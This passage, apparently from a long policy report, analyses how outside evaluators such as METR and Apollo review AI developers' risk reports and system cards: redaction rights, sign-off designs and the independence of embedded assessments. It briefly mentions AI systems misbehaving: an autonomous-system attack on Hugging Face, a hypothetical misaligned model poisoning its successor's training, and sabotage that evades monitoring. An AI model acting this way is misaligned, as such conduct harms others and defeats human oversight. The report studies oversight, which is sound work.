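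The reviews don't show everything that METR's criticism achieved, because some objections were settled privately. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but it did not share the explanation, so readers have to trust that it was a good one.

### When the evidence was inadequate

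METR's third review, in May 2026, was its most critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's risk report dated February 2026. Anthropic argued in that section that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

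METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Anthropic had also given METR some further evidence in private, which helped but was not enough.

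Anthropic's case again relied on the survey in which it had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

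METR thought the wording might also have encouraged sceptical answers. The survey said Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also objected more broadly that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research.

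The survey also shows why a second review can be worthwhile. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a less sceptical answer, including two who said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR called that claim a minor overstatement and wrote that all five had changed their answers. While working on the May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which meant that METR's March review had contained the same error.

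METR again produced two versions of its review. In March, it had Anthropic's revised text when it wrote the second version, but in May it relied on changes Anthropic had not yet published. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements, so it removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated review.

### Whether Anthropic changed the public reports

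It is unclear whether Anthropic published either set of changes. METR wrote in March, and again in May, that it expected Anthropic to do so. Anthropic keeps a public log of updates to its safety policy and related documents. The log records the publication of the Opus 4.6 report in February, but as of May 26 it had no entry for a revised version. The log may not list every correction, so Anthropic could have replaced the file without adding an entry.

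A weakness of the two-version method is that only Anthropic can change the public document, even though METR can show that its criticism changed a draft. METR did not promise to tell readers if the expected changes never appeared. Someone who relied on METR's updated May review might assume that Anthropic had corrected the survey result when it had not.

METR did not review every report that followed. In April, Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers. METR's list of reviews does not include one of that report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR's review of an Anthropic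 section on misalignment followed in October, and a second review, on automated research, followed in November.

Most of these reviews appear to be voluntary. Anthropic's safety policy requires an external review only if a risk report covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that outsiders can't properly judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

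### Doubts about METR's independence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's review of the report as independent. Some critics doubt METR's independence from Anthropic, citing an old funding connection. In 2022, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reportedly recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, the nonprofit that METR was then part of. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time was Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky is also one of the pilot report's four authors.

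The connection is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence of bias. The grants came three years before the review and went to METR's parent organisation, and the critics have not shown that the grants influenced anything METR wrote. METR's general response to such doubts is its policy of disclosing any conflict of interest that it can't mitigate. The first three reviews disclose none, so METR presumably didn't consider this connection an unresolved conflict, but readers might have preferred to judge for themselves.

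METR's need for access is a more serious concern, because it could not have written these reviews without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic also chose METR as the reviewer. Anthropic's policy warns against choosing reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR has donors and can test public models without anyone's permission, so it isn't in that position. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, which should make it harder for the company to pick a lenient one.

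Anthropic could also have vetoed the March and May reviews. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future checks to cover only confidential information. Throughout both reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on them. This was a useful protection, because people would have noticed if a veto had stopped a review from appearing. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, could withdraw without the public knowing that they had taken part.

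Anthropic got one change when it checked the Opus 4.6 reviews. METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May reviews.

The content of METR's reviews is better evidence of its independence than its funding is. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times, so we can't tell from these reviews whether Anthropic would have let METR publish one that rejected it. METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic in November is more informative, although by then Anthropic could only make redactions.

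METR has also been careful not to exaggerate its role. Its staff have said they wrote their early post about not being an auditor partly because people might otherwise assume that METR oversaw AI companies and would raise the alarm if it found something seriously wrong.

### How far the example carries over to system cards

An evaluator could check a system card's account of its test much more easily than METR could check a risk report. METR had to ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report because the evidence belonged to Anthropic. If OpenAI summarises a METR test, METR could compare the summary with the results and conclusions it already has. The only confidential material it would need to see is the summary itself.

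METR's marking scheme would need some changes to work for summaries of someone else's test. It separates the truth of a claim from the quality of the argument for it, but such a summary mainly has to be accurate and complete. For instance, METR might have written that each sentence in OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-5.6 Sol was accurate, but that the paragraph left out one of METR's main reasons for its judgement about automated research.

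A developer would also find it harder to leave a disagreement unresolved. Anthropic could go on believing that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals after METR said it was uncertain, but a developer can hardly publish an account of METR's opinion that METR has rejected. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to settle the disagreement before publication. Readers would then never learn what the first draft said unless the evaluator published its objections to it, as METR did by publishing its review of Anthropic's original report.

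The schedule would be harder to copy. METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot, four on the Opus 4.6 report and nine on the section on automated research. All three reviews covered models that were already on sale. The slow pace was a drawback, because by the time METR published its May review, Anthropic had already assessed the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

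A system card comes out on launch day, and the testing may finish only shortly before. An evaluator could read a few paragraphs in an hour or two, which wouldn't delay the card much, but Anthropic's check of METR's text could delay it more. METR submitted its March reviews to Anthropic eight days before publishing them and its May reviews eleven days before. If a developer took that long to clear an evaluator's comments on a system card, the comments would probably miss the launch.

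METR also benefited from waiting, because its agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 depended partly on what had happened since the release. An evaluator working before launch has no such evidence. It could still say whether a developer had described the evaluator's test fairly, but if the developer also wanted it to agree that the model was safe, it might have to refuse or say that it didn't know.

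METR may put less effort into launch-day assessments in future. It writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than assessing one model at launch.

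## Why do developers want the last word, and which reasons hold?

Developers have good reasons to correct mistakes, keep trade secrets out of print and withhold details that would help an attacker. These reasons justify removing some evidence and commenting on an evaluator's draft, but not controlling how a system card states the evaluator's conclusions. A developer's interest in the public message of a release might justify that control, but readers value an outside evaluator largely because it doesn't share this interest.

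Developers have written more about why they withhold information than about why they keep the final say over their cards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how member companies use outside assessors, covers secrecy, security, cost and the uneven quality of outside tests. It doesn't discuss who should decide the wording of an evaluator section, so developers' arguments for the final say based on a coherent card, the launch date and the release message are mostly implicit.

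### Trade secrets

An evaluator can learn things that a competitor would want to know. Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as information about computing power and training. The Frontier Model Forum favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

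The developer can also argue that an evaluator may not recognise a secret if it has never trained a large model. Suppose an evaluator wrote that a model had improved surprisingly little for the computing power spent on it. The sentence contains no figures, but it could save a lot of money for a rival planning a similar training run. Nobody can take the sentence back after publication, so it is reasonable for the developer to read the text first and have such a sentence removed.

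However, the developer doesn't need to replace the sentence with a more flattering one or hide that something is missing. The evaluator can still state its conclusion and tell readers that it can't show them part of the evidence. Trade secrets also have little to do with most corrections an evaluator might want in a system card. For example, a competitor would learn no secrets from the sentence "METR does not consider this estimate reliable."

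The case is difficult when the conclusion itself is commercially sensitive, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Even then, Anthropic let METR publish its overall judgement in November 2026 while redacting most of the best evidence for it.

### Dangerous technical detail

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when an evaluator has found a weakness they haven't yet fixed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed information about safeguards "could enable exploitation". Someone may also be able to work out an attack by combining a harmless-looking detail with information published elsewhere, so a cautious developer may want to cut more than the evaluator thinks necessary.

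The developer isn't always the better judge of what is dangerous, though. The Forum writes that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. SecureBio, for example, may know better than OpenAI which sentence about a virus should stay private. Concern about dangerous detail is therefore a reason to let either side remove it, but not to give the developer control over the rest of the account.

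Readers can usually understand that an attack succeeded without knowing how it works. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had broken the safeguards in every round of testing, and it didn't need to publish the attacks to do so.

A developer can fairly ask for a delay when just knowing that a weakness exists would help attackers. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a November 2026 announcement, include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay protects users while the company makes the repair, but if it has no end date, it mostly protects the company.

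### Factual accuracy

Evaluators make mistakes, and a wrong number published on launch day may circulate for months. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outsiders' methods vary in quality. It also notes that the result of any test can change with small changes in the prompt or with settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A developer that has worked with a model for months may immediately spot a wrong setting that an evaluator with three days' access missed.

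A developer should therefore be able to read the evaluator's draft, point out errors and publish a reply if the two still disagree. It should not have a veto, partly because the developer may be the one who is wrong. The developer will also probably search hard for a bug in the test if its model gets an alarming score, but may not search at all if a similar bug produces a reassuring score.

Tests that other people can repeat would settle some of these disputes. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

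Accuracy is an equally good reason to give the evaluator the last word on the developer's summary. Although OpenAI knows its model best, Apollo knows best what it tested and how confident it is in the result. The Forum lists cases where "safety claims may extend beyond what the data supports" among the things outside reviewers can identify, and a summary is quite likely to contain this kind of mistake.

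OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it shares its summaries with evaluators to confirm that the summaries are accurate. But accuracy can't explain why its 2025 sample contracts give OpenAI a right to approve the evaluator's text without giving the evaluator an equivalent right.

### A coherent card and a fixed launch date

A card with seven or eight evaluator sections needs an editor. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so assessors design and analyse their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. If every evaluator wrote its own section and nobody edited them, the sections might use different names for the same model and define deception differently. An editor at OpenAI can fix these inconsistencies. OpenAI can also put an evaluator's result beside its own and explain why they differ, which the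 evaluator may not have enough information to do.

However, an evaluator could approve all of these edits. An edit for style can also change the meaning. If OpenAI shortened "Apollo did not find evidence of sabotage" to "the model did not commit sabotage", the card would be easier to read but would claim more than Apollo had found. Having the final say hasn't made OpenAI's cards especially consistent, either. OpenAI reported very different rates of test awareness for GPT-5.5 in two cards and did not explain the difference.

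Protecting the launch date is a better reason for a developer to resist a veto. If every evaluator had to approve its section, the model couldn't come out until the slowest one had done so. Suppose that a card has seven evaluators and each has a 95% chance of approving its text on time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven approve on time is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the developer would miss its date about 30% of the time.

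An evaluator with a veto could also refuse to approve a fair summary until it got something unrelated, such as longer access to the next model. The developer may also still be changing the model's safeguards in the final days before release, which could make text the evaluator has already approved out of date.

These are good objections to giving evaluators an unlimited veto, but they don't justify giving the developer unlimited control. A deadline for comments would prevent most of the delay. If an evaluator missed the deadline, the developer could publish on time and add any correction later, as OpenAI already does with its own material.

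### The release message

A company launching a product wants to decide how the public hears about it. There is a reasonable case for this, even if it can sound like a bad motive. A system card is the developer's own publication, and readers will treat its sentences as the company's claims. The developer also remains responsible for the model. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" even when outside evaluators work inside the company.

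Evaluators may also have messages they want to promote. An evaluator that relies on donations can benefit from publicity, and a frightening sentence usually attracts more of it than a careful one. While outside testing is mostly voluntary, developers with no protection against this might invite fewer evaluators, or only friendly ones, and the public would lose out.

A developer includes an evaluator's judgement because readers will trust it more than the developer's own. They trust it on the assumption that the evaluator decided what to conclude. If the developer adjusts the conclusion to suit the launch, it uses the evaluator's reputation to support a statement the evaluator might not have made. The developer doesn't need that control, because it can already choose the card's introduction, the order of its sections, the launch announcement and its reply to any criticism.

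A disagreement about one number shows how much wording can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

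Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But a reader could easily have thought the company was well below a factor of two, when it was very close to two and unsure whether it was above or below. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

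Anthropic could probably have used its right of redaction to remove the 1.97 figure from METR's review, but it evidently didn't. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not use confidentiality as an excuse to protect its message. However, it already had less control over that message, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named the acceleration of AI research as a major concern in September.

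### What embedded evaluators may publish

The late-2026 agreements for embedded assessments show how far developers insist on these powers when they give outsiders deeper access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access".

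Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first, in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's description of its terms, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

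| Assessment | What the developer may do to the evaluator's report | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
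| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo's terms come closest to separating confidentiality from messaging. OpenAI has agreed that it can't ask for a redaction "simply" because a finding makes it look bad. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's 2025 sample contracts, which stated no limits on its right of approval. But the word "simply" still allows OpenAI to ask when it also has another reason. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitoring missed a particular kind of sabotage, the finding would be embarrassing, but it might also help someone evade the monitoring. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the evidence on security grounds and avoid the embarrassment as well.

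Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is therefore important. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

Anthropic cannot veto the publication of a METR report, but it could redact most of one, because almost everything METR learns inside the company is non-public.

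The word "request" in the OpenAI agreements leaves it unclear whether OpenAI can insist on a redaction. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and can take a disagreement about redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce doesn't explain what happens if it still refuses to remove something after those discussions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, which suggests that OpenAI expects to win such disputes.

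Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is much broader than redacting a trade secret, because it applies whatever the results contain. OpenAI could argue that even a general finding might reveal that an unannounced model exists or what it can do. But some of the worst risks may appear before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor's training. Under Transluce's terms, the public might never hear about such a finding.

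Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings. This is a sensible protection against OpenAI's managers burying bad news, but it doesn't help readers outside the company judge whether the committee responded well.

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful, but readers shouldn't give it the same weight as a report written mainly for the public.

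These terms all concern what evaluators may publish themselves. Transluce does not mention any right to check how OpenAI summarises Transluce's findings, in a system card or anywhere else.

### Employees' statements

Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

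OpenAI has a fair argument for this rule. An engineer may speak loosely, misremember a date or describe a system no longer in use, and an evaluator could then publish the remark as a fact about the company. Checking the remark with OpenAI first would catch such mistakes.

But the rule gives OpenAI more than a chance to correct errors. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If Apollo found logs that confirmed this, it could publish the finding. If it had only the engineer's word, it would need OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant, but presumably not what the engineer had said. A rule meant only to ensure accuracy would let Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's denial. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove anything confidential.

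OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees who have something critical to say. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that a process exists for getting statements about things they learn informally.

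Employees may also have become more nervous about talking to outsiders after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that fear and unclear rules were weakening "third-party accountability". The three have an obvious grievance, but they know how this kind of cooperation worked in practice.

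### Criticism of OpenAI's access

Most of the public criticism has been about what the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the organisations seemed to be able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

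OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic said the same in September about both access and the reporting of findings. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but he insisted that they didn't meet that promise.

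The argument became more serious in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations and internal use. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test.

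Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give Apollo. He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may offer more later, so it is too early to say how much access Apollo will get. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

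The dispute is good evidence that an evaluator with a right to describe the conditions it works under may use it. Apollo complained publicly less than a month after the announcement, while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the pilot. If the agreement had kept its terms secret, readers might have learned of the problem only from a vague sentence in the final report, or not at all.

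But the right to publish helps much less if the evaluator has seen too little to reach a conclusion. Without enough access, Apollo could not make an unfavourable finding about internal use, so OpenAI would not need to redact one. Transluce will partly address this by reporting which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

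## Which form of evaluator sign-off would serve readers best?

A short statement from the evaluator, placed next to the developer's summary in the system card, would probably serve readers best. The evaluator would say whether the summary is fair and what it leaves out, and link to its own report. Because the two sides wouldn't have to agree, the developer could keep control of its own text and release its model on time.

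A developer can give an evaluator a say in four other ways. It can show the evaluator a draft and invite comments, get the evaluator's recorded consent to the exact wording, print a section the evaluator has written, or link to a report the evaluator can publish without approval.

The form of sign-off can affect what readers conclude from a system card. Suppose an evaluator finds an attack that gets past all of a model's safeguards against hacking. The developer changes the safeguards, but a technical fault stops the evaluator from testing the new version before launch. The developer then drafts this sentence for its system card: "The evaluator found a weakness in our safeguards, and we have addressed it." The sentence is arguably true, but most readers would conclude that the fix works, though nobody outside the company knows whether it does. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.5,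 although it disclosed the missing check.

| Design | What a reader of the card would see |
|---|---|
| Advance sight with comments | The developer's sentence. If the evaluator objects, the developer may add that the fix is untested. |
| Recorded consent to the wording | "The evaluator found a weakness in our safeguards. We changed them, but the evaluator could not test the new version. The evaluator approved this description." If the two sides can't agree, possibly nothing. |
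| Section written by the evaluator | "We found an attack that got past all of the safeguards. The developer told us it had fixed the problem, but we could not check." |
| Statement of agreement and dissent | The developer's sentence, followed by: "We agree that we found this weakness. We have not tested the fix and do not know whether it works." |
| Link to the evaluator's own report | The developer's sentence and a link. Anyone who opens the report learns about the missing check. |

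### Advance sight with comments

OpenAI already shows evaluators its summaries before release, which catches honest mistakes. In the invented case, the evaluator would reply that it hadn't tested the fix, and a developer acting in good faith would add a sentence to say so.

However, the developer can ignore the comments. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an outside auditor's report while preventing undue influence on its conclusions. This arrangement makes sense when the auditor writes the report. But when the developer writes the summary, the evaluator can only correct facts, and the developer decides how to present the evaluator's conclusions.

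Showing the evaluator a draft before publication can even make a bad summary more convincing. If the developer writes in a card that it "shared this section with the evaluator before publication", many readers will assume that the evaluator was happy with it. The developer could prevent this by giving the date it sent the draft and saying whether the evaluator still objects to anything. Readers would then know if the evaluator had received the draft only the evening before launch.

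### Recorded consent to the wording

METR's sign-off on the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 test shows that recorded consent can work, at least for one evaluator and a short text. Recorded consent prevents the developer from attributing to the evaluator a view it never accepted. It also gives the evaluator a good reason to read the final text closely, because the approval will be public.

The approval needs a date and must apply to a specific version of the model and its safeguards, because the developer may change them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for audits, whose findings should come with explicit assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

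Consent also gives the two sides something to bargain over. The developer in the invented case wants to write that it has "addressed" the weakness, while the evaluator wants to write that nobody outside the company has verified the fix. They might settle on "the developer has taken steps to address the weakness, and further testing will follow". Both could honestly approve that sentence, but it hides the lack of outside verification, which is the fact that matters most. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect similar arguments over what belongs in an evaluator's own summary report. They give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness, which someone may want to leave out because it did no harm.

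A bigger problem arises if the section is dropped when the evaluator refuses consent. A developer that would rather not mention the attack could then hide it by proposing wording that no serious evaluator would accept. To prevent this, the two sides could agree in advance that after a refusal the developer will publish its own account, label it as lacking the evaluator's consent, and print or link to the evaluator's objection.

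Even when the sign-off process works well, hurried readers may mistake an evaluator's approval of a paragraph for approval of the model. The label "The evaluator approved this description of its test" is safer than "Approved by the evaluator".

### A section written by the evaluator

Zhipu AI's 2025 promise of an unredacted report comes closest to this design. METR's first draft for the Claude Opus 5.5 card at least shows that an evaluator can write a suitable text on a developer's schedule.

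Printing the evaluator's text unchanged removes any doubt about who wrote it. "We" means the evaluator, any hedging is the evaluator's own, and the developer can reply in a separate paragraph. The evaluator and developer only have to agree on the text's length and on which secrets to remove.

But outsiders don't automatically write good reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave only 16.6% of these settings, though the developers gave none.

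Reuel and colleagues also found that when several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These are published benchmark scores, not confidential pre-launch tests, so they are only indirect evidence about system cards. Still, readers would probably struggle to compare seven evaluator-written sections in one card.

A common template would help with this. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The level of assurance, as they use the term, is how much an auditor could check for itself and how much it had to take on trust. They define four levels and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. An evaluator section could state its level of assurance in a line such as "We tested the model ourselves but relied on the developer's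 description of its safeguards."

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. But UK AISI notes in its summary of the paper that evaluators should still withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, including what they have learned about jailbreaks. A rule that the developer must print the evaluator's text unchanged therefore needs an exception for dangerous or confidential details. The developer could ask for a passage to be removed but wouldn't write the replacement.

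A developer that promises to print whatever an evaluator sends risks having to publish exaggerated or badly written text in its own document. It might respond by inviting only evaluators it expects to be lenient. It could also keep its promise but put the section 70 pages into the card, far from the claims about safeguards that most people will read.

### A statement of agreement and dissent

With this design, the developer keeps its own wording, but the evaluator can contradict it in a printed reply. The developer would send the finished section to the evaluator a few days before launch. The evaluator would reply in perhaps 150 words, saying whether the section describes its test accurately, whether it omits anything that would change a reader's mind, and which of the developer's conclusions it accepts, doubts or couldn't assess. The developer would print the reply unchanged. If the reply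 was late, the developer would note in the card that the evaluator had not yet responded, then add the reply when it arrived.

An evaluator with its own statement can't delay the launch and doesn't have to settle for a vague compromise. If it disagrees, readers see its objection instead of the gap that a failed negotiation over consent might have left. Readers can also learn more from silence, because they know the evaluator saw the text and could have objected.

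Seven statements of 150 words each would add only about 1,050 words to a card that may run to well over 70 pages.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a developer will tolerate public disagreement from an evaluator, though those reviews took weeks and appeared as separate documents. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, has since asked companies to allow similar disagreement by using several evaluators and encouraging them to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity.

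Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public assessments that verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This would work well for a system card because the developer would have to make claims definite enough to test. "We have addressed the weakness" is too vague, but an evaluator could test "our final safeguards block this attack". In the invented case, the evaluator could neither verify nor falsify that claim, so the evaluator's statement would need a clear category for claims that nobody outside the company could check. Otherwise, the developer might describe the result as "no disagreement".

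The statement has weaknesses too. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may word its criticism so politely that readers miss it. The developer may quote the agreement in its launch announcement and leave out the dissent. If the evaluator sees only its own section, it can't object to a misleading sentence about its work in the introduction, so it should see every passage in the card that mentions or relies on its test.

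### A link to the evaluator's own report

An evaluator's own report gives readers far more information than a 150-word statement can. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes an independent report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

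These practices build on AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard in December 2025. Evaluators have therefore largely written these rules themselves. They know what was wrong with the old terms, but they also have an interest in rules that strengthen their own position.

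Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, go into more detail. They wrote their recommendations for embedded assessments, but four of them would apply just as well to an evaluator's report on a new model:

- The evaluator keeps editorial control of its report.
- The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. It may not redact a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.
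- The evaluator tells readers whether any redaction is material to its conclusions.
- The developer publishes a response that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and gives its reasons for rejecting the others. It then reports on its progress.

The published response would be especially useful in the invented case. The evaluator could recommend a second test within 30 days of launch, and the developer would have to accept it or explain publicly why not. The other designs give readers no reason to expect that anyone will check the fix.

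The permitted grounds for redaction determine how narrow the right is. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which would let a developer remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information. The Forum's narrower list covers critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, but has no general category for commercial sensitivity. A developer could use that category to remove almost any bad news about a product, because such news is commercially sensitive.

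Security is on both lists, so the developer in the invented case could argue that publishing "nobody has verified this fix" would encourage attackers to try the safeguards. That might justify delaying publication for a few days while the evaluator runs the missing test. The Forum's requirement that the redaction process be time-limited would help stop the delay from lasting months.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that longer reports matter less than clear commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers can't block the findings. Recent agreements have given developers more power than this. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms.

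Even with perfect terms, many readers of the card won't open a separate report. SecureBio also plans to continue publishing reports only "when necessary and helpful", so some tests may not have one. A link therefore works better with a short statement in the card than in place of one.

### Dropping strict evaluators and withdrawing quietly

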